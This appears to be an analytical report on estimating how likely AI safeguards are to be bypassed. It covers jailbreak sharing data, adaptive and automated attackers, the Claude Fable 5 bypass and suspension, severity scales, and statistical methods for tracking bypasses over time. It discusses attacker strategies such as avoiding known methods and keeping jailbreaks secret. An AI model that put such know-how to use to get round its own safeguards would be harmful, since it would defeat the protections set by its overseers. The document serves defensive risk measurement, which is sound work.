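The most detailed data on sharing come from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. People had posted them on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. The prompts came from 803 user accounts, more than four times the number of active testers in the first Constitutional Classifiers programme. Most of these people were amateurs, and 79% of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one of them shared 36 over 250 days.

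Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted an average of 42 days and involved two accounts. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that people repost and vary the jailbreaks that work, while the rest soon vanish. An attacker would choose a jailbreak that works, so the 208-day average is probably more relevant.

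These lifetimes only roughly indicate how long a jailbreak stays useful. They measure how long people kept posting variants, but a saved copy works until the developer blocks it. Collection also stopped after a year, when three of the 11 large families were still appearing.

Public posts can also lag well behind private use. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues think this delay may have been deliberate, because the people who posted the prompts asked others to keep them off public platforms to avoid detection. A developer that watched only public sites would have missed that family for more than three months.

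Public jailbreaks may have become less useful since then. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial models with 198 jailbreaks that online communities had shared between January and May 2025, and found that success on one model carried over to others only to a limited extent. The sample is small and includes only jailbreaks their software found. However, the AI Security Institute's experts used a public attack to get past one system's biological safeguards in minutes.

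A shared jailbreak doesn't cause harm immediately if the attacker still has months of work to do. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a sudden failure of the safeguards, the yearly risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. If news of the jailbreak attracts more attackers, the developer has less time to respond.

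### Newcomers after release

The testers search for jailbreaks before release, under the developer's rules, and release opens the search to everyone else. Anthropic's public demonstration, for instance, attracted more than 30 times as many people as the company had invited to its first classifier programme. Shen and colleagues report that a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in its first six months, which put it among the largest 5% of forums on the site. Most members only read, though, and Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there.

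Some searchers also leave, as bounty hunters do when new programmes open, so the pool can change completely without growing.

Newcomers can lower the average skill of the people searching for a bypass while raising the skill of the best among them. Suppose a release brings in 10,000 casual users, each with a 0.001% chance of finding a bypass, and ten specialists, each with a 5% chance. The average chance is 0.006%, but the chance that at least one person finds a bypass is 46%. Without the specialists, who account for five sixths of the expected finds, it would be less than 10%. A developer that saw the success rate per user fall after release might conclude that its safeguards were holding up well, even though the specialists who pose most of the risk had just arrived.

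A more capable model might attract specialists because bypassing its safeguards is more valuable. Someone planning a biological attack gains nothing from breaking a model that provides no more information than a textbook. If a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step, the same person has a reason to spend months trying to break it. People who never attacked the old model will then attack the new one, so a record of attempts on the old model would underestimate the number of attackers.

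The evidence from 2023 doesn't support a simple link between a model's capability and the attention it gets from attackers. On one website where users had to name the model that a jailbreak was for, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and less than 3% were for the more capable GPT-4. Hobbyists seem to have targeted the model that most people used. However, the most prolific account in the data moved quickly to newer models, and people with a serious purpose may behave more like that account than like the average hobbyist.

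### Attackers who study the defence

Developers build safeguards against the methods they know about. If testers then use those same methods, the safeguards will look strong whether or not they would stop new ones. An attacker who notices that the known methods fail will try others.

For example, testers might spend 95% of their attempts on familiar methods, which the safeguards always block, and 5% on unfamiliar ones, which succeed once in 200 attempts. Their overall success rate is 0.025% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 2.5% chance of finding a bypass. But an attacker who has learned to avoid the familiar methods succeeds once in 200 attempts, which raises the chance to 39%. The increase comes from knowing which methods to avoid, not from greater talent or weaker safeguards. An attacker can learn this from a few dozen refusals or from other people's published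 failures.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recently proposed defences and got past them, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original tests of most had put the rate near zero. They used plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their results therefore can't supply a value of p for an attacker with a limited budget, but they show that a near-zero success rate from a fixed set of attacks is no evidence of a low p.

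Testing against attackers who adapt is still incomplete for newer uses of AI. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such testing as limited in scope for defences of web-browsing agents. It distinguishes attackers who don't know which defence they face from attackers who adjust to it over several rounds.

A safeguard can also become less effective when no attacker is studying it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on data from one month of 2023 and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector, so the decline came from ordinary changes in the jailbreaks people were sharing. Weekly retraining largely prevented the decline.

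The detector's decline doesn't independently confirm what Shen and colleagues found, because Piet and colleagues used part of the same data. They also used votes on a website to simulate how common some jailbreaks were each day, since developers don't release their traffic. A deployed detector could decline faster or slower, and would probably decline faster if attackers were trying to evade it.

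Davies expects attacks to grow more complex wherever there are dedicated adversaries. Testers can adapt too, as his team does, but a test lasts a few weeks, while attackers can study the same safeguards for as long as they stay in use.

### One person with many searchers

N counts people, which made sense when each person could do only a limited amount of searching. Even before AI did much of the work, that amount varied enormously from person to person. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 AI security puzzles over 400 days. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, about 2,100 times as many.

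Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only about 5% of the efforts involved automation. Automation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who can write automation software may be more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which made persistent users more likely to be counted in that group. On some puzzles that called for creative thinking, people who succeeded by hand did so faster than those who succeeded with automation.

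AI models can now search for jailbreaks themselves. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, concluded that reasoning models make jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. A person can then buy the skill and effort that used to limit what they could do.

When attackers can pay for a jailbreak search, their total budget predicts success better than their number does. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost roughly $278. If each dollar buys the same chance of success, an attacker with $10 has a 3.5% chance of finding one, and an attacker with $1,000 has a 97% chance. A hundred attackers with $10 each have the same 97% chance between them, though a developer that counted attackers would treat them as a very different threat from the one with $1,000.

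Bug bounties show how quickly automation can change a pool of searchers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports to its bounty in 2025 were legitimate (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He closed the bounty at the start of February 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless AI-generated reports. By April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability. These figures imply that the project was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities per month as in 2025.

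In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools and says many other projects have seen it too, though the end of the cash rewards may also have discouraged people who sent junk. By late May he put the rate of reports at four to five times that of 2024, in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* counts over 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents in one reporting period, nearly half of them valid.

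The surge was in flaws found in ordinary software, and AI may be better or worse at finding jailbreaks. But the surge still makes older bounty data a doubtful guide to future searches for software flaws or jailbreaks. Rediscovery rates from 2017 describe people who worked mostly by hand. If a bounty program that had been yielding few bugs suddenly yields six times as many, the earlier slowdown came from the limits of the searchers rather than a shortage of bugs.

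A thousand AI searchers are not equivalent to a thousand people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Stenberg reports that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicate reports. Timm and colleagues' formula for the effective number of similar jailbreaks also gives a rough correction for similar searchers, with ρ as the correlation between the results of any two. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand AI testers count as about ten independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above ten. If all thousand fail, the upper limit on p is then about 26%, not the 0.3% that the rule of three would give for a thousand independent testers. The same correction applies to an attacker who runs a thousand copies of one model.

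Stenberg warns that criminals can find the same curl flaws by using the same tools. If testers and attackers use the same tools, the testers' findings will cover more of what attackers would find than they did when the two groups had different habits. This overlap reduces the risk only if the developer repairs the flaws before attackers exploit them, and Stenberg says the volume of reports is overloading the people who do the repairs.

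### A target that changes

The model would change even if the attackers stayed the same. Shen and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, using questions on 13 subjects that ranged from malware to financial advice. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version | Plain requests | Common jailbreaks, average | Less common jailbreaks, average | Less common jailbreaks, best |
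|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% | 87% |

A test in March would have predicted the June results very well but the November results very badly. By November, the model refused even harmless arithmetic questions that came with a jailbreak, but it answered requests without one as often as before. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised jailbreaks.

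The update blocked most of the well-known jailbreaks but not all of the rare ones. Three of the 129 less common jailbreaks in the sample still worked more than 80% of the time. When Shen and colleagues altered the common jailbreaks, the average success rate of those jailbreaks went back up from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. A developer that tested the update only against the exact jailbreaks it knew would have overestimated the protection it gave.

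Updates can also create new weaknesses. Stenberg writes that curl's developers keep introducing flaws when they fix bugs and add features. A safeguard retrained to block one jailbreak may likewise become weaker against other attacks, and tests run before the retraining can't detect this.

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its models and classifiers every 24 hours. If each update had a one-in-1,000 chance of creating a new bypass, the chance of at least one new bypass within a year would be 31%. Daily updates also shorten the life of the bypasses that attackers already have. Whether the risk rises or falls therefore depends on how fast updates remove old bypasses compared with how fast they create new ones, and a single test before release can't measure either rate.

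New tools can change the system being attacked even when the model stays the same. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which one model went along with 12% of harmful requests in a chat window, but 74% when controlling a web browser, without any jailbreak. If a developer tests a model as a chatbot and later lets it use a browser, the chatbot result is weak evidence of how the new product will behave.

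### When the assumption is good enough

Assuming a fixed attacker population can still be acceptable over a short period if access is restricted, the system doesn't change, and the attackers don't share what they find.

In the sharing example, meeting either of the first two conditions greatly lowers the chance of a public bypass. With 10,000 curious users, that chance is 63% over a year, but about 2% in any one week if they search at an even pace. If the developer admits only 200 users with the same habits, the chance is 2% over the whole year and 0.04% in a week. When a public bypass is this unlikely, the ten attackers' own searches matter again, and the formula for N independent attackers is a reasonable approximation.

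People don't search for jailbreaks at an even pace, and the first week is the least typical. In the software bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied, the total number of reports grew roughly as t^0.6, so the first week would bring about 9% of the first year's reports, compared with 2% at an even pace. If searches for jailbreaks follow the same curve, the chance of a public bypass in the week after an open release is also about 9%.

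The period must also end before the next significant change to the system. For GPT-3.5, a March test remained a good guide for at least three months. Developers know when they will update a model or give it new tools, so they can tell when an old result no longer applies, even if they know nothing about the attackers.

A month-long trial of an unchanging model with a hundred vetted customers could meet all four conditions. An earlier limit, such as a 4.8% chance of any success by three attackers after 183 testers failed, would then apply fairly well if the attackers were no more skilled than the testers. For an open release lasting a year, the same figure could be far too low. The developer can set the length of the trial, the number of customers and the date of the next update, but has much less control over whether a customer privately shares a bypass with friends.

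## What did the public release of Claude Fable 5 add to its pre-release tests?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after tests in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted the model over a bypass. The release allowed people Anthropic had not recruited to look for bypasses, and the company published enough about its earlier tests for readers to judge whether finding one should have been surprising.

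Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend important software. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. An attacker who bypasses the classifiers therefore gains only the abilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

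### What testers found before launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which let the model complete one cyber task, from universal ones, which unblock most or all cyber tasks. Most testers worked on a set of realistic attack tasks that earlier Claude models could usually complete, so a failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model. None of the testers in the table found a universal jailbreak.

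| Testers | System they attacked | Effort | Narrower successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
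| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | An exploit for the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks |

The statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true but leaves out several partial successes. In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The institute was still testing when the model came out. It cautioned that its times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks done by AI agents.

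Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. The institute's experts needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that did get such answers, and a test limited to known jailbreaks would have missed it.

The two bounties are hard to combine because nearly all the attempts came from the public one, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8. The private bounty tested Fable 5 directly but had only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. There would have been a 96% chance of that result if submissions succeeded at the public bounty's rate of two in 100,000, and the result can't rule out a rate 75 times as high.

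Participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They had no access to Anthropic's API, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The automated attacker could rewind. It tried the same tasks with several models and completed 73% with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones, at least against that attacker.

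Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams. The system card accounts for only part of that time. It also omits the number of participants in either bounty, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit per tester like the one for the first Constitutional Classifiers programme.

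### The shutdown and the return

Outsiders began reporting possible jailbreaks soon after the launch. Anthropic dismissed the reports it had received by 12 June as showing either benign responses or minor findings that gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that day, the company received a government directive barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a script that kept sending the model short messages to record when he lost access, which was just before 10 pm.

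By the next day, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had found the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed this. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

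The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. An attacker who keeps trying would probably get such a reply eventually, so the risk depends on whether those replies are as harmless as Anthropic says.

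The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### A minor finding or a threat to national security?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to require a recall, nearly all frontier model releases would stop.

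The government's case is harder to assess because most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June. When the government allowed Mythos 5 to partially return, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in talks with the company, which doesn't explain the original decision either.

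There is still a case for caution, because only safeguards separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, and those abilities worried officials. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours, although Techzine considered the bypass minor "at most" and the government's response excessive. An official who believed the claim might have treated any gap in the safeguards as urgent until someone showed its extent.

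Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. In Fortune, Ma (2026) cited a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings and said the research wasn't aimed at offensive use. Kahn (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. The executive Ma cited may have been Moussouris, in which case both opinions came from the same person.

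The disagreement is about whether to judge the answers the researchers got or the answers their technique could have produced. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers the answers they got. If the researchers' report covered five vulnerabilities and weaker models could find all five, the rule for zero events would still allow for those models being unable to find up to 45% of the vulnerabilities the technique finds in future. That limit assumes the five were a random sample, and the researchers may have chosen easy targets. Testing the technique on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would be more informative. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its post describes only the comparison on the reported vulnerabilities.

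The exploit code can also be judged in two ways under Anthropic's own categories. Anthropic's July post on the safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so by that standard the code was a failure of the safeguards, even though it was harmless when judged by what an attacker gained.

### How predictable was a narrow bypass?

The public bounty produced two task-specific jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. If people found them at the same rate after the release, the chance of at least one more would depend on the total hours they spent searching, as shown below. The range reflects the uncertainty in a rate based on two successes.

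| Hours of searching after release | Chance of a task-specific jailbreak | 95% range | Upper limit on the chance of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2%–51% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 21%–99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 91%–100% | almost 100% |

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in every 100,000 of 100 million users spent an hour looking for a bypass, they would spend 1,000 hours in total. The test results therefore suggested that someone would probably find a narrow jailbreak soon after release, even if the safeguards were good.

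A finding that was likely whether the safeguards were good or weak can't change the assessment much. If attackers had an 86% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak within days against good safeguards, and a 99.9% chance against weak ones, finding one would raise the odds that the safeguards are weak by only about a sixth. A universal jailbreak within three days would have been much stronger evidence of weak safeguards, since Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

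The rate in the table may be too low for the kind of bypass that alarmed the government. The bounty's tasks covered exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into systems. A tester who only got the model to point out vulnerabilities would not have completed one, so the result could have gone uncounted.

Anthropic's caution also increased the number of possible minor bypasses. The company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 dangerous kinds of request and testers can get past it on 1% of them. If the developer also blocks 300 harmless kinds with the same failure rate, the expected number of bypasses rises from one to four, although the model is no more dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* classifies the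 jailbreaks reported by then as minor, distinct from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

### An unknown number of searchers

The release added a finding but no success rate, because nobody has published how many people tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards in those three days or how long they spent. One success in 100 hours of attempts would suggest much weaker safeguards than one in 100,000 hours.

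The Amazon researchers were also unusual newcomers. Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that gives defenders access to Mythos models, and its researchers reported what they found. Their success shows that professionals outside the main test could find something its participants hadn't reported, but not how an anonymous criminal would fare. Anthropic also doesn't say in its posts when the researchers did this work, so some of it may have preceded the launch.

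The case is also known because a government intervened, so it is a poor guide to how often releases expose new bypasses. It concerns cyber safeguards, where classifiers have to distinguish attackers from defenders who need much of the same help. Fable 5 routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 from the start, which left far fewer borderline cases in those fields.

Later evidence is mostly favourable to Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which FAR.AI published four weeks after the redeployment, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks under the same conditions in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. But Gleave and his co-author wrote days later that a jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so withstanding that test does not guarantee that a model will resist other jailbreaks.

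In September, Anthropic published a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the report included no cases involving Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of copying a model's capabilities. Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and the report covers selected cases that Anthropic detected.

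### A common scale for severity

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a way of grading jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
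- Breadth: how many different targets or attack tasks it works on
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it

The sum determines the lowest level the jailbreak can receive. Graders may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

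Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding implies a capability gain of zero, and so CJS-0. If the government judged that there was any gain, the other three scores would count too, and Moussouris's view that the jailbreak was easy suggests that some of them could be high. The scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed, but it would not have settled the dispute. An independent grader with access to both Fable 5 and the comparison models could do more to settle it.

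A count of graded jailbreaks would still be hard to interpret, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A fall in severe jailbreaks from one year to the next could mean that safeguards had improved or that rival models had caught up.

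Adding the scores also hides differences that matter for risk. A powerful jailbreak that only a few specialists could find may get the same total as a weaker one that anybody can look up. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, discoverability depends partly on whether a technique is already public or a tester reported it confidentially. A leak can raise a jailbreak's score even if neither the technique nor the model has changed. Recording the four scores separately, with the date and the comparison models, would make later analysis possible.

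Changing the severity scale can also change what a clean test result means. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak. For its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means CJS-4, a universal jailbreak that takes months of specialist work might not qualify, so the second report could be true even if testers had found such a jailbreak.

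The Frontier Model Forum's cross-company framework, published in November 2026, scores similar qualities from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign. That is a lower bar than the system card's for a universal jailbreak, which must work on "most or all cyber tasks". If developers used different definitions, their jailbreak counts could not be compared.

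Even if jailbreaks were all graded on one agreed scale, a list of them would not show how many people had searched for jailbreaks or how many had found one and not reported it. A developer that opens a new reporting channel, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 on HackerOne after the shutdown, may also receive more reports even if its model is no less secure than before.

Repeated tests with a known number of attempts avoid this problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which ran the Fable 5 bounties with Anthropic, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its figures for chemical misuse were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But its safeguard benchmarks cover chemical and biological weapons, not the cyberattacks at issue with Fable 5.

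## What can be estimated while attackers and safeguards keep changing?

A test before release covers one version of a model and one group of testers. A developer that repeats the test at regular intervals can estimate how fast bypasses appear, how long they last and how many the testers miss. Ecologists use repeated surveys to make similar estimates for animal populations that change through births, deaths and migration during the study.

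### Counting a population that changes

The standard way to extend capture-recapture to a changing population is the Jolly-Seber model, which Nichols and Hines (2002) credit to papers that Jolly and Seber each published in 1965. Researchers use the pattern of recaptures over several samples to estimate detection (the chance of catching an animal that is present), survival (the chance that it is still there at the next sample) and entry (the number of newcomers between samples). For bypasses, survival would mean that a bypass still works at the next round of testing, and entry would mean that a new one has started to work.

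Suppose a developer holds four quarterly rounds of testing, and testers find ten kinds of bypass in the first round and again in the third or fourth. All ten must have worked during the second round too, unless they stopped working and then started again. If testers found five of the ten in the second round, they were finding about half of the kinds that worked. They found 20 kinds in total that round, so about 40 worked. Suppose the same method gives 36 for the third round, and 70% of the kinds found in the second round still work. If that rate applies to all 40, then 28 survived and eight of the 36 are new.

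The last step is the weakest for jailbreaks. Montana State University's *Robust Design* lists equal survival for all individuals as one of the method's assumptions, but developers repair only the bypasses they know about. If the 20 unknown kinds all survived, 34 of the original 40 would still be open, and only two of the 36 would be new.

If a developer patches every bypass as soon as it is found, there are no recaptures, and the detection rate can't be estimated. A capture-recapture model can handle some losses of this kind. *Abundance, survival, recruitment and effectiveness of sterilization of free-roaming dogs*, a Brazilian study, put a minus sign on the records of euthanised dogs so that the model would not treat them as still available to be caught. Patched bypasses can be recorded the same way if only some of those found are patched.

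The testers also have to be equally likely to find old and new bypasses. Montana State University's *Estimating abundance & recruitment with mark-recapture methods* gives this as the extra assumption needed to estimate population size and new arrivals as well as survival. A bounty that pays only for novel jailbreaks violates it. The same notes require the study area to stay the same size, but adding the model to a new product enlarges it.

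In the notes' worked example, the estimated population falls from 74 to 59 between the second and third of six samples, but about 17 of the 59 are newcomers. The number of open bypasses can similarly fall even as new ones appear. The method also gives no population estimate for the first or last sample, because it needs records of which animals were present both before and after. A developer would therefore get no estimate for the version now in use, since that is the last sample.

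Ecologists have a solution called the robust design, in which each main sample consists of several short ones, close enough together that the population hardly changes. Nichols and Hines explain that the overlap between the short samples gives a population estimate for each main sample. A developer could freeze a copy of the model for three weeks each quarter and have separate teams search it each week. Short samples also help with animals that leave and come back. *On the use of secondary capture-recapture samples to estimate temporary emigration* (1995) shows that a single sample per period can't distinguish temporary absence from a low chance of capture. With only one search per quarter, a bypass that one update disables and the next restores would look like one that is merely hard to find. But the robust design doesn't solve the problem Link described, because some bypasses may be so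 hard to find that they barely affect the overlap.

Counting attackers in this way is harder still, because the developer would have to recognise a banned attacker who returns with a new account. Otherwise each returning attacker is counted as a new one, which makes the estimate of entry too high and the estimate of survival too low.

### Discovery rates that vary over time

Software reliability researchers usually model the dates of discoveries instead of recaptures. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) describes one of the simplest models, by Goel and Okumoto, in which the expected number of distinct faults found by time t is

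m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of faults that endless testing would find, and b is the rate at which testers find each one. If a is 20 and b is 0.1 per week, testers should find about 12.6 faults in the first ten weeks and about 2.4 in the next four. The chance that they find at least one new fault in those four weeks is 91%. A developer could fit this curve to its bounty reports to forecast how many faults testers will find in the next month.

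The curve levels off because it is based on the assumption that the number of faults is fixed. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) tested six models on three web browsers and found that discoveries in software that evolves over a long life can slow more than once and then rise steadily again. A developer that fitted the curve during one of the slow periods would conclude that few faults remained.

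Models that fit past data may also forecast badly. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) criticises earlier studies for checking the fit at a single moment and not trying to predict later periods, such as the next quarter. Many also lumped all versions of a program together and did not clearly define a vulnerability. Ozment decided against fitting a discovery model to data on the operating system OpenBSD because some discoveries had led to others, as often happens with jailbreaks too.

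OpenBSD is an easier case than an AI model because it changes slowly. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed it for seven and a half years and found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already present when the study began. AI developers replace whole models much faster. OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5 for only about three months, which leaves little data for fitting a curve.

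Elapsed time is also a poor measure of testing effort, because reports fall when bug hunters leave. *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues) adds the testers' activities to the model, which requires records of those activities. The table shows what each approach would need for jailbreaks.

| Method | What it estimates | Data needed |
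|---|---|---|
| Jolly-Seber | Entry, survival and detection | At least four rounds, with every kind found in each round, including old ones |
| Robust design | The same, plus the number open in the latest round | Several separate searches of a frozen version in each round |
| Discovery curve | The rate of new finds | The date, model version and search effort behind each find, and the effort that found nothing |

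No developer appears to have published complete data for any of the three. The closest public record is Shen and colleagues' 2023 collection of jailbreak prompts, which shows when people posted each family of prompts but not how many people searched for jailbreaks or whether an old prompt still worked.

### How long does a bypass stay usable?

If new bypasses keep appearing, the answer to "does a bypass exist?" will sooner or later be yes. A developer can learn more by asking how often one is open and for how long. Suppose new bypasses appear four times a year on average, independently of one another, and each takes ten days on average to close. The share of time with at least one open bypass is

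1 − exp(−4 × 10/365) ≈ 10%

This share depends only on the average closing time, but the number of long openings also depends on how closing times vary. If closing times follow an exponential distribution, exp(−30/10), or 5%, of openings last longer than 30 days. That is one every five years on average, or an 18% chance of at least one in any given year. Long openings matter for harms that require prolonged assistance, because a ten-day bypass may be of little use to someone who needs months of help with a weapon.

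The next table varies the closing times. In the third row, 90% of bypasses close after an average of one day and the other 10% after an average of 91 days, so the overall average is still ten days. The last row adds one bypass a year that its finder keeps secret for 180 days.

| Closing times | Share of time exposed | Openings per year over 30 days | Openings per year over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
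| Always ten days | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, ten days on average | 10% | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Mostly one day, sometimes months | 10% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Exponential, plus one secret bypass a year | 45% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The first three developers could all report an average closing time of ten days, but the third has about 300 times as many openings that last longer than 90 days as the second. A developer should therefore publish how long every opening took to close, and include those still open as censored observations.

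The secret bypass has such a large effect because closing time should be measured from when an attacker can first use a bypass, whereas developers usually measure it from when a report arrives. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so that companies won't close it. Closing times measured only on reported bypasses are therefore too short.

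Short openings are also less reassuring if an attacker can pause when one bypass closes and resume when another opens. In the basic example, some bypass is open for about 38 days a year. Such an attacker, if they heard of every bypass, would get 30 days of assistance in about nine and a half months, even if no single bypass lasted that long. Most attackers wouldn't hear of every one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes grading each jailbreak partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce it. A developer could use these grades to calculate separate exposure times for public bypasses and for those only a few specialists know.

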